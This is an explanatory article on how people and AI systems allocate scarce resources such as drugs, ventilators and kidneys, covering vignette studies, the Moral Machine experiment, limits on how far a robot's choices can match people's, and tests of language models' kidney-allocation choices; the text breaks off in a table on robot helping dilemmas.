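# Do People Agree with the Moral Choices of Robots About Who Gets Scarce Resources?

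## What is an allocation dilemma, and what counts as agreeing with a robot?

An allocation dilemma is a choice about who receives a good that cannot go to everyone with a claim to it. For example, a hospital robot has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. Vera is sicker and will probably die tonight without it. Tom could survive for a few days without it, but the drug would give him a 75% chance of recovering, compared with 25% for Vera. No second dose will arrive in time for either patient, and the robot gives the only dose to Tom.

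People made such choices long before anyone considered giving them to machines. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, report that in the 1940s an expert committee sent the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians, and that in the 1960s committees in Seattle chose which patients would get scarce dialysis machines, partly by their social worth. Research with actual robots involves less vital resources. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm hand out wooden blocks, sometimes unequally, to people building a tower together. To study life-and-death choices, researchers mostly use stories like Vera and Tom's.

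### Withholding a good and doing harm

Psychologists who study moral choice have relied heavily on a different problem, the sacrificial dilemma, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save others. In the famous trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone turns it towards one. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the tram case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which also describes a shortage much like the robot's. One patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a drug, and five others would each survive on a fifth of it. Foot wrote that we would save the five and, with regret, let the one die. But she thought we would not feel justified in killing someone to make a serum from the body, even if that were the only way to save several patients and the numbers were similar.

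Foot explained the difference by two duties. We have a duty to aid people and a generally stricter duty not to injure them. With the scarce drug, "we are weighing aid against aid". With the serum, the doctors would injure one person to aid others. Vera and Tom's case is aid against aid, because whoever goes without dies of the illness, and that death is of no use to the other patient. Foot thought we would also be inclined to class some failures to act with injuries, such as letting a beggar starve because the hospital wants bodies for research. Her distinction is therefore not simply between acting and failing to act.

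So a person can think it right to give Tom the dose because it is likelier to save him, and monstrous to kill Vera for the same gain. Researchers tend to label both choices "utilitarian", which in these studies means the option that saves or benefits the most people. The opposite, "deontological" choice follows a rule, such as not to kill, whatever the total benefit. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, distinguished two attitudes within the utilitarian label, a tolerance for harming some people for the greater good ("instrumental harm") and an equal concern for everyone's welfare ("impartial beneficence"), and found that the two are independent among laypeople. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021), in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, gave the same questionnaire to 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries. The two attitudes correlated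 at only 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Answers to the trolley problem were much more closely related to tolerance for harm (0.26 and 0.39 in two versions) than to concern for everyone (0.11 and 0.10).

The attitudes also affect how people judge whoever does the choosing. In an experiment with 23,929 participants across 22 countries, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* found that leaders who endorsed instrumental harm lost trust and leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence gained it.

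Some of people's views on tram dilemmas carry over to hospitals. Navajas and colleagues also asked whether younger patients should get ventilators first. People who tolerated harm tended to say yes, while people high in impartial beneficence tended to favour treating all patients alike. That pattern comes from a statistical summary of five pandemic dilemmas combined, so it is weak evidence about ventilators alone.

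Researchers also differ on where to draw the border between allocation dilemmas and sacrificial ones. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* treats a triage decision over scarce oxygen as a sacrificial dilemma. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) starts from the Moral Machine experiment, which studied whom people in 117 countries would want a self-driving car to spare in a crash. To test social robots, it changes the question from "whom to spare" to "whom to help first". By Foot's reasoning, these questions are closer than they look, because a car that must hit somebody has to injure one person or another, much as the robot has to help one person or another first. They still differ, since someone who would never let a coin flip decide whom a car hits might happily let one decide who gets a dose.

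### Who should get the dose?

Persad and colleagues examined eight allocation principles and concluded that none is enough alone. They say a hospital can fix principles that overlook something relevant by combining them, but they would drop principles that consider something irrelevant.

If the aim is the most benefit, the choice can depend on whether benefit means lives or years of life. Tom is the better choice for saving lives, since his chance of recovery is three times Vera's. But say Vera is 30 and could expect another 50 years, and Tom is 68 and could expect 12. The dose then yields on average 12.5 years if it goes to Vera (a quarter of 50) and 9 if it goes to Tom (three quarters of 12), so Vera is the better choice for years of life.

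Greatest need, or "sickest first", also gives the dose to Vera, who will die tonight without it. Persad and colleagues reject this principle because it ignores how well the treatment will work and because it assumes the shortage will pass. Tom will be just as sick in a few days, and there will be no dose for him then either. Youth is a separate reason to choose Vera, who has lived fewer years than Tom. But strictly favoring the youngest would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old woman, which seems wrong to many people.

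A lottery gives both patients an equal chance of the dose, but not of surviving. With a coin toss, Vera has a one in eight chance of recovery and Tom has three in eight. Lotteries are quick and hard to corrupt, and their results do not depend on any differences between patients. Hospitals have rarely used them. *Lottery or Triage?* cites a widely read article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that recommended random allocation during the pandemic, but only between patients with similar prognoses, which Vera and Tom do not have. Under first come, first served, Tom gets the dose if he arrived at nine and Vera at noon. This is less random than it looks, because people with money, information and a car tend to arrive first.

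Desert concerns what patients have done in the past. The hospital might owe Vera something because she once volunteered for the risky trial that tested this drug. Desert can also count against a patient. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) includes a principle that gives lower priority to people whose own risky behaviour brought on their illness. Either way, someone has to pry into the patients' lives. Social usefulness concerns what patients will contribute, and would favour Vera if she were a nurse whom the ward needed back in an epidemic. This principle has a bad history. When the Seattle committees favoured parents and churchgoers, a critic remarked that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure".

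Actual rules mix these principles and lead to different decisions in cases like this one. Swiss law on donor organs, as Krütli and colleagues describe it, puts patients in immediate danger of death first and expected medical benefit second, so Vera would get the dose. The *New England Journal* article put the greatest benefit first, which favours Tom on a simple count of lives. Research on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that answer questions in words, uses the same principles. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tests how LLMs allocate medical resources, starts from maximising benefit, equal treatment and priority for the worst off. Which of these principles the public prefers is an empirical question, and laypeople often prefer different ones from ethicists.

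### Five ways to agree with the robot

Researchers who study whether people agree with a machine's choice ask participants very different questions. Each question below measures something a headline might call agreement.

| Measure | The question, put about the dose |
|---|---|
| Verdict agreement | Would you have given the dose to Tom too? |
| Approval | How moral, fair or blameworthy was it to give Tom the dose? |
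| Decider preference | Should a robot, a doctor or some other procedure make this choice? |
| Delegation | You are the doctor on duty. Will you choose, or hand the choice to the robot? |
| Value delegation | May the robot, or the company that built it, settle whether need or the odds of recovery should count for more? |

Verdict agreement is the share of cases in which a person would choose the same option as the machine. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares LLMs with people in this way. Its review of earlier kidney studies notes that people consistently disagree and hesitate, even in tightly controlled experiments, so a machine cannot match everyone.

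Approval is a rating of a choice the robot has already made. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports experiments with 3,752 participants in all, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. Those ratings do not show how many participants would have made the same choice themselves.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change people's answers. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked what should be done rather than what was fair, because the word "fair" tends to make people think of equality and helping the needy, while broader questions lead them to consider the total benefit as well. For example, someone might call a coin toss the fairest way to choose between Vera and Tom and still want Tom to have the drug.

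It also matters when people are asked to judge the robot. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) had 40 people play a video game in which a small humanoid robot divided its help between the player and a rival. The players' view of the robot's fairness changed during the game, so a single rating at the end would have missed some of those changes.

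Decider preference is different from delegation, because a person can tell a survey that doctors should decide and then let a machine decide in a real case. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human or another procedure to an algorithm that does as well or better.

The same person can agree with a robot on one measure and disagree on another. Ruth, a nurse on the ward, would have given the dose to Tom, so she agrees with the robot's verdict and might rate it six out of seven for fairness. She still objects that the robot made the choice. She thinks a doctor should have made it, because somebody has to face Vera's family and answer for the decision, and she wouldn't have handed the decision to a robot had it been hers. She also wants to know who at the manufacturer decided that the odds of recovery matter more than urgency. Vera's brother disagrees with the verdict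 because he would have given Vera the dose, but he would rather have the robot choose than a doctor who plays golf with Tom. A survey with only one of these questions could count either Ruth or the brother as agreeing with the robot, depending on the question.

### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people are randomly assigned to read and judge versions of a short story that differ in one or more details. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) reports one that is directly relevant to the line between withholding and harming. In the spring of 2020, 607 American adults each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital short of lifesaving resources. In one version, the hospital gave its resources to the new patients with the best chances of recovery. In another,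 it took resources from patients who already had them and gave them to patients with better chances, as if the robot had unhooked Vera from the drip to treat Tom.

Participants then rated how much they agreed that the policy was good and that they would choose this hospital for themselves or a loved one, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The researchers averaged the two ratings because they were closely correlated. They also excluded 121 people who had misread the story. Giving to new patients scored 4.58 on average, and taking from existing ones scored 3.86.

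Random assignment spreads people who are old, religious or recently hospitalised across the groups, so the groups should differ systematically only in what they read. This lets the researchers attribute the gap between groups to the story. Since each person sees only one version, participants can't work out the point of the study and adjust their answers to match. But the researchers can compare only averages, so they can't tell whether a given participant would have changed their mind after reading a different version.

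An effect size lets readers compare such a gap with gaps measured on other scales. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Here the difference is 0.72 points and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so *d* is 0.56. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.56 means that a random reader of the giving version would give a higher score than a random reader of the taking version about two times in three.

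A mean of 4.58 is slightly above the neutral point of 4. It is an average rating, not the percentage of people who agree, so it could reflect mild approval from nearly everyone or a split between strong supporters and opponents. Buckwalter and Peterson suggest that the drop to 3.86 may occur because people feel that taking a lifesaving resource away from a patient amounts to killing.

Researchers vary both the decider and the decision to test whether a robot makes a difference. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) used four groups for a story close to the trolley problem, in which either a human or a robot recommended either acting or not acting. Designs like this can detect a human-robot asymmetry, where people judge the same act differently when a robot does it.

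Studies also use different words for the machine, such as "robot", "AI" or "algorithm". Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the word matters by repeating an earlier experiment on workplace decisions with 622 people and changing only what the decision-maker was called. Participants rated an "algorithm" as fairer and more trustworthy overall than "artificial intelligence". When the task was assigning maintenance work in a factory, they trusted a "robot" or a "computer program" about as much as a human manager, as in the original experiment, but trusted "artificial intelligence" and an "algorithm" less.

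However, the original experiment itself used the word "algorithm", so the label cannot explain the whole discrepancy. Robots also differ from algorithms in more than name. Claure and colleagues point out that an algorithm in finance or criminal justice often decides a case once, whereas a robot keeps making decisions among the people it serves and can physically hurt them.

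## What do people choose themselves, and how much agreement can a robot reach?

The more people disagree about who should get a scarce resource, the fewer of them a robot's choice can match. Most of the recent evidence on how much people agree comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers in several countries asked the public who should get a ventilator, the machine that breathes for patients who can't.

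### Choosing between two patients

*Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) comes closest to the case of Vera and Tom. In August 2023, the researchers asked 1,998 people from an online panel in North America and Europe to imagine sitting on an ethics committee. Two patients need the only ventilator, and neither has a real chance of surviving without it. Each participant saw ten pairs of patients, with details drawn at random, and had to pick one patient from each of the first five pairs.

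Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a patient's chance of being picked. Having an 80% chance of survival instead of 20% raised the chance of being picked by 29.9 percentage points. Being 75 instead of 25 lowered it by 28.3 points. Having children added 9.4 points, vaccination 7.7 and volunteer work 3.8, while being overweight subtracted 3. Disability made no clear difference.

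One of the two big effects favors Vera and the other favors Tom. If the effects simply add up, people would split almost evenly between a 25-year-old with a 20% chance and a 75-year-old with an 80% chance. Vera, at 30, and Tom, at 68, are fairly close to that pair. But Vera will also die sooner than Tom without the dose, and Keßler and Krumpal's patients did not differ in that way.

When asked, people say that urgency matters a great deal. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 505 British adults in late 2020 to rate 30 features of patients from +3 (counts strongly in favour of getting the ventilator) to -3 (counts strongly against). About 86% said that dying very soon without a ventilator should count in a patient's favour. Respondents agreed much less about a low chance of survival, which 51% counted against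 the patient, 28% counted in the patient's favour, and 21% counted neither way. Chan and colleagues suggest that the 28% may have seen such a patient as worse off and so more deserving of help.

The British answers on age were very different from Keßler and Krumpal's. Only 21% of the British participants said that being older should count against a patient, and the average rating slightly favoured the older patient. Both the samples and the tasks differed. Keßler and Krumpal's participants had to turn someone away in each of the first five pairs, while the British participants could call age neutral, or give an older patient a point or two, without denying anyone treatment.

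Buckwalter and Peterson asked people in the United States about whole policies instead of patients. In the first of their three experiments, people who read about a hospital short of lifesaving resources gave "sickest first" an average of 5.10 out of 7, "best chances of recovery first" 4.59, arrival order 3.50, and importance to society 2.23. In the second experiment, which included the same four policies in the same words, the top two scored almost the same, at 4.70 and 4.58, so the results don't clearly show that Americans put need ahead of lives saved. Arrival order and importance to society scored low again.

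Arrival order did better in two other situations. When the hospital had plenty for everyone, it scored 5.08. When the question was whether to take resources from patients who already had them, the policy of leaving the resources with those patients scored 4.54, the only policy in that situation clearly above the neutral point. Keßler and Krumpal, however, found that whether a patient was already on the ventilator made no difference to people's choices. One likely reason is that their participants saw this as one of eight lines in a patient's profile, whereas Buckwalter and Peterson's participants read about a policy solely about whether to take resources away.

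Individuals also hold conflicting views. Keßler and Krumpal had 1,998 people each rate the fairness of eight procedures from 1 to 6. Giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival came first with 5.0, and "sickest first" came third with 4.2, although the two often favour different patients. Many people could therefore consider a robot fair whichever of the two it followed.

### People who would rather not rank patients

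All these questions assume that someone will compare the patients. Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, allowed for people who reject the comparison. They surveyed representative samples of 1,000 people each in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, and 7,599 website volunteers from 20 countries. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much a hospital should consider each of five criteria: chance of recovery, age, later quality of life, past help in fighting the virus, and future help in fighting it. They also rated arrival order and a lottery, which ignore all five criteria. The researchers counted a person as accepting a criterion if that person rated it above both arrival order and the lottery.

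The five criteria can be combined in 32 ways. The largest group in each of the four national samples (23% to 35%) accepted none of the criteria, and the next largest (12% to 23%) accepted all five. These were also the two largest groups in all 20 volunteer samples. The lottery had little support, averaging between 13 and 19 in the national samples, compared with 50 to 66 for arrival order.

The counting rule makes people look more divided than they may be. Someone who rates arrival order 70 and chance of recovery 69 counts as rejecting chance of recovery, though they would hardly object if a hospital used it. In France and Japan, people who rejected chance of recovery by this rule still rated it above 50 on average. Chance of recovery was the least divisive criterion, and most people accepted it in two of the four national samples.

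Personal characteristics don't predict people's answers well. American conservatives were more likely than other Americans to reject all the criteria, while French conservatives were less likely than other French people to do so. Fewer people rejected all the criteria in countries with more COVID-19 deaths, but Awad and colleagues doubt that the deaths changed people's minds, because rejection did not follow the death rate across American states or over time.

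Who loses under a policy can matter more. In Buckwalter and Peterson's third experiment, a hospital learns that its policy of saving the most lives disadvantages one group of patients because they are less likely to recover. The hospital either keeps the policy or gives the group equal priority, which saves fewer lives overall. When the group was people of colour, keeping the policy scored 3.90 and changing it scored 4.91. The differences were smaller for disabled and elderly patients, and the original policy scored slightly higher for people with addictions, but none of these three differences was statistically significant.

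### The Moral Machine experiment

The volunteers in the ventilator survey came from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 for what became the best-known study of how people want machines to make life-and-death choices. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The researchers asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" and visitors clicked on one of the two outcomes, usually for 13 crashes.

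The crashes differed in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Some of the potential victims were pets. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had stronger preferences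 for women and fit people than the others did, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. Edmond Awad said in Robohub's *how should autonomous vehicles be programmed* that the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon".

The visitors were people with an internet connection and an interest in the subject, and they weren't chosen to represent their countries. The researchers warned policymakers against treating the results as the final word. The choices were also about harm rather than aid, and the victims' fates were certain, unlike Vera's and Tom's.

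People in the study were divided even over one of the three strongest preferences in the data, which was for sparing the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. In a choice between a young group and an old one, that means about 74.5% of decisions spared the young and 25.5% spared the old.

### One drink for two guests

Some choices affect several people at once without anyone going entirely without. Gates and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to imagine a hotel manager who can serve only one kind of drink to two guests. The guests have said how much they enjoy each drink, and a higher number means more enjoyment. One set of four drinks worked out like this:

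| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | Least inequality |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | Best for the worst-off |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | Largest total |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | Highest single score |

The first drink would make the guests almost equally happy, but both would be happier with the second. The third has a total two points higher than the second, but the less happy guest gets one point less.

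Each participant chose from 20 such sets. In most sets a single drink satisfied several rules, so the researchers used a statistical model to find the rule that best fitted each person's choices overall. With a human manager, "best for the worst-off" fitted 83% of participants and "largest total" 3%. With a robot manager, the figures were 63% and 17%. The difference was not statistically significant, but each condition had only about 35 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

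Another group imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. "Best for the worst-off" described the choices of only 48% of them, and more people chose the largest total or the highest single score. Some explained their choices as a gamble, reasoning that one of the two might as well be very happy.

People also took earlier rounds into account. When 24 participants served two drinks in a row to the same guests, "best for the worst-off" fitted 87% of them if the researchers added the two drinks together, and clearly fewer if they looked at each drink separately. A robot that favours one guest in the first round may therefore be doing what people want, as long as it compensates in the second.

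Gates and colleagues also estimated the average preferences of half the participants and used them to predict what the other half would choose from sets not used in the estimate. The predictions were right 72.9% of the time for the human manager and 66.4% for the robot, compared with 25% for guessing. A single policy for everyone therefore missed more than a quarter of the choices, even though most participants followed the same rule and nobody's life was at stake.

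### The ceiling on agreement

A robot that gives everyone the same answer cannot avoid some of those misses. Suppose a share *p* of people, more than half, would give the dose to Tom. A robot that gives it to Tom matches *p* of them, and one that gives it to Vera matches the remaining 1 - *p*. Choosing between them at random does not help, because a robot that picks Tom with probability *q* matches, on average, a share (1 - *p*) + *q*(2*p* - 1), which is largest when *q* is 1. So *p* is the highest verdict agreement the robot can reach, however good its reasoning is.

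People agree less often with each other. Two people picked at random both choose Tom with probability *p*² and both choose Vera with probability (1 - *p*)², so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 - *p*)².

| Share favouring the more popular option | Most a robot can match | Two random people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% |
| Average | about 72% | 63.5% |

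A robot that faces one dilemma of each kind and always sides with the majority will match people's choices about 72% of the time. No robot that gives the same answer for everyone could do better on these three dilemmas, though many people would be alarmed to read that a robot disagreed with the public in 28% of life-and-death cases. The robot would also agree with people more often than they agree with one another. It needs no special moral insight to do this, because it always sides with the majority and a random person sometimes doesn't.

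An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how divided people were over the cases. A rate of 70% is close to the maximum on these three dilemmas, but poor on a set where 95% of people favour the same option each time. Researchers tend to pick hard cases because easy ones are dull, and this lowers the highest agreement rate any robot can reach. A coin toss gets 50% on any two-way choice, so the best possible robot would beat it by about 22 points on these three dilemmas.

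The average also doesn't show which cases the robot got wrong. A robot that sides with the minority only in the 55% dilemma scores 68%, a drop hardly anyone would notice, while one that does so only in the 90% dilemma scores 45%.

Some researchers score a machine against the majority's choice instead of each person's. The robot that always sides with the majority then scores 100% on the same three dilemmas, even though more than a quarter of individual answers differ from its choices. Anyone comparing AI systems' choices with people's needs to know which measure a study reports.

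A robot can exceed the ceiling if it gives different people different answers. Suppose 80% of one town would give the dose to Tom, but only 40% of another town of the same size would. Overall, 60% favour Tom, so a robot with a single answer can match at most 60% of people. If it chooses Tom in the first town and Vera in the second, it matches 80% of the first and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. This works only when the majorities favour different choices. The Moral Machine's clusters all preferred the young and differed only in how strongly, so a robot would gain nothing on that choice by adjusting its answer to the cluster.

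A robot can also reach more agreement by considering more details of each case. The 74.5% figure for sparing the young is an average over crashes that differed in other ways, such as who was crossing illegally. If most people would spare the old in some of those crashes, a robot that could identify them would agree with more people's choices than one that went by age alone.

### When people may answer "undecided"

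The calculation so far assumes that everyone picks one of two options. With a third option, the largest share can fall below half, and two random people agree less often. For example, a robot that counts a low chance of survival against a patient matches 51% of the British participants, the most it can match with any one answer. Two of those participants picked at random would agree only 38% of the time (0.51² + 0.28² + 0.21²).

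The robot's agreement rate depends on how researchers count the 21% of people who were neutral. Leaving them out raises the rate to 65%, and counting them as content with either answer raises it to 72%. All three figures are correct, so researchers need to explain how they counted neutral answers. On obesity, 25% of the British participants were on each side and 50% were neutral, so a robot that has to take a side matches only a quarter of them.

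In the last five pairs, Keßler and Krumpal also let participants leave the choice to a lottery, and participants did so 20.3% of the time. A robot that always names a patient could match at most 79.7% of the answers to those pairs, even if everyone who named a patient named the same one. Most participants (61.6%) used the lottery at least once, although participants rated a lottery as the least fair procedure. Perhaps they disliked it as a general policy but wanted it when two patients seemed about equally deserving. That would fit earlier research on organ allocation, cited by Chan and colleagues, in which people often declined to choose when the difference between patients was small.

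Some people who choose a lottery firmly believe in equal chances, while others may simply be undecided. If a study leaves out the third answer, both groups have to name a patient. Say that of 100 people, 60 want Tom to have the dose, 20 want Vera to, and 20 can't decide. If the undecided 20 have to choose and split evenly, the study will count 70 people as agreeing with the robot that gave the dose to Tom, though ten of them had no preference for him.

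## How often do the choices of AI systems match people's choices?

AI systems usually choose as most people do when one patient has the advantage in every respect, but often choose differently when each patient has some advantages. Eight large language models matched individual people's choices between randomly generated pairs of kidney patients 54% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

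Those rates come from *Who Gets the Kidney?*, which researchers from Penn State and Mozilla.ai presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Llama 3.3 from Meta, V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 from Google. The human answers came from earlier studies. In most of the experiments, the transplant almost always works and the patient who goes without it will probably die within a year, so unlike Vera and Tom, the patients do not differ in their odds or urgency.

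### Fourteen pairs of patients

In the simplest experiment, the patients could differ in age (18, 32, 55 or 90), in how much they drank before their diagnosis (up to two drinks a day) and in how many dependents they had (up to two). In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one of these traits.

Most people favoured the younger patient, the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependents. The models generally made the same choices based on age and drinking, but not on dependents. In one pair, both patients were 32-year-old non-drinkers, but one had a single dependent and the other had two. GPT-4o gave the kidney to the patient with two dependents every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave it to the patient with one dependent in 92% of its 60 runs.

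When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice changed in five of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never did. The changes came in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents, so the models' answers on that trait may reflect the order of the patients as much as any settled priority.

About 17% of the human answers went against the majority, so a model that gives everyone the same answer could match at most about 83% of the human answers. The models were much more uniform, and in eight of them, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers differed from the model's usual choice.

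### When the traits conflict

A second experiment used eight patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). In an earlier study, 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers gave each model the same pairs 30 times and ranked the patients by how often each was chosen.

People and models all put the two young light drinkers at the top and the two old heavy drinkers at the bottom. They disagreed about the four patients in between:

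| Rank | People, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Young heavy drinker, healthy | Young heavy drinker, healthy | Old light drinker, healthy |
| 4 | Old light drinker, healthy | Young heavy drinker, past cancer | Old light drinker, past cancer |
| 5 | Young heavy drinker, past cancer | Old light drinker, healthy | Young heavy drinker, healthy |
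| 6 | Old light drinker, past cancer | Old light drinker, past cancer | Young heavy drinker, past cancer |

People cared more about age than about drinking, but a history of cancer could lead them to favor an older patient. The DeepSeek models ranked every young patient above every old one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker. For the other three models, health made a difference, as it did for people, but drinking mattered more than age.

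These rankings also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking first when they answered all the questions in one conversation, and age first when they answered each question in a new conversation.

In a third experiment, the researchers compared the models with 150 human respondents on cases borrowed from an earlier team, including some designed to divide people and some easy ones. When one patient was better on every trait, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In several of the divisive cases, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. For the models, having child dependents or drinking less rarely made up for a record of serious crimes. The models also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and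 less to time on the waiting list.

A model that sides with the minority only when people are almost evenly split may match nearly as many people as one that always sides with the majority, because the two groups are almost the same size in those cases.

### The option to flip a coin

The researchers then repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it at similar rates across most of the pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it much less often than people did, and the other models hardly chose it at all.

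When the researchers replaced the coin-flip option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", the models still nearly always named a patient. Turning up the randomness setting for a model's output made GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 choose the coin flip almost every time, but by then they were often producing gibberish.

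### Training models on people's choices

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the choices of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 randomly generated pairs. They used each person's first 30 choices for training and the last 10 for testing. The table gives the share of test choices that each model matched.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
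|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (small) | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 (large) | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

Before fine-tuning, the models matched people's choices between two options only slightly more often than chance. A decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, matched 78% after training on the same choices, about 20 points more than the models before fine-tuning. The tree gives everyone the same answer to the same pair, so a model with that limitation can probably match at least 78% of the choices on these pairs.

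Fine-tuning was less successful at matching people's indecision. None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. All of them did so fairly often afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient. When the person had flipped a coin, the models picked a patient more than 75% of the time.

A machine could match people's choices more often by giving different people different answers. In the same data, a small neural network trained on 20 of one person's choices predicted 82% of that person's next 20. Large language models given the same 20 choices as examples in their instructions predicted only 51% to 64%, about the same as without the examples.

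Adjusting models has also raised their agreement with physicians on medical questions that don't involve allocating resources. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared three models with a panel of physicians on 44 cases about patients' autonomy. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0 and 0.32 before adjustment and between 0.73 and 0.82 after. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.77.

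All the kidney results rely on the choices of a narrow group of people. The participants in *Who Gets the Kidney?* had no specified medical training, and most came from Western, educated populations. A model fine-tuned on their choices might match people elsewhere less well.

### Newer models that leave the choice to chance

In August 2026, three of the same researchers reported nearly the opposite result about coin flips. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tested 19 versions of 12 models, running seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In its main allocation experiment, the models could give a kidney to either of two patients or decide at random. One patient had never harmed their own health, and the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped.

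In an earlier study, 68% of people asked the same question chose the patient without the bad habit, 3% chose the other patient, and 29% left it to chance. The models mostly left it to chance. Models that reasoned at length before answering chose the patient without the habit 9% of the time, and the other models did so 25% of the time.

A model that always leaves the choice to chance agrees with 29% of these people, while one that always picks the patient without the habit agrees with 68%. Llama 4 Scout almost always picked the patient without the habit, so its agreement was close to the maximum, even though it never left the choice to chance. The researchers considered GPT-5.4 mini the closest to people in its overall mix of answers, but matching that mix is a different goal from agreeing with as many people as possible, and GPT-5.4 mini picked the patient with the habit about 20% of the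 time.

People and the models gave nearly the same ratings of the patient's responsibility for the habit, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But they differed on whether the habit should affect the decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated the unfairness of deciding by it at 5.6, and people rated it at 3.9.

These models left much more to chance than the earlier ones, which almost never did so. The researchers point to the story, in which the two patients differ in only one way and the models decline to act on that difference. The models were also newer, which may be part of the explanation. Calling the third option "flip a coin" made no difference, so the wording was not the reason. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar leaning in 11 models, all of which put justice ahead of other medical values and mostly took it to mean equal distribution.

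### Robots that decide whom to help first

None of the kidney questions mentions a robot. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, also presented at FAccT in June 2026, Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci told the models that they were running one. They took three trade-offs from the Moral Machine's car crashes and turned each into a choice about whom a robot should help first. They wrote one story for each of three settings:

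| Trade-off | Care | Education | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many or few | Therapy for three dementia patients or one | Tutoring for five failing students or two | Evacuating three hotel guests or one |
| Young or old | Comforting a child or a grandparent | A respirator for a younger or an older student | A welfare appointment for a young jobless adult or an older adult with chronic needs |
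| High or low status | Rehabilitation for a chief executive or a homeless patient | A robotics kit for a star student or an ordinary one | A new ticket for a celebrity or an ordinary traveller |

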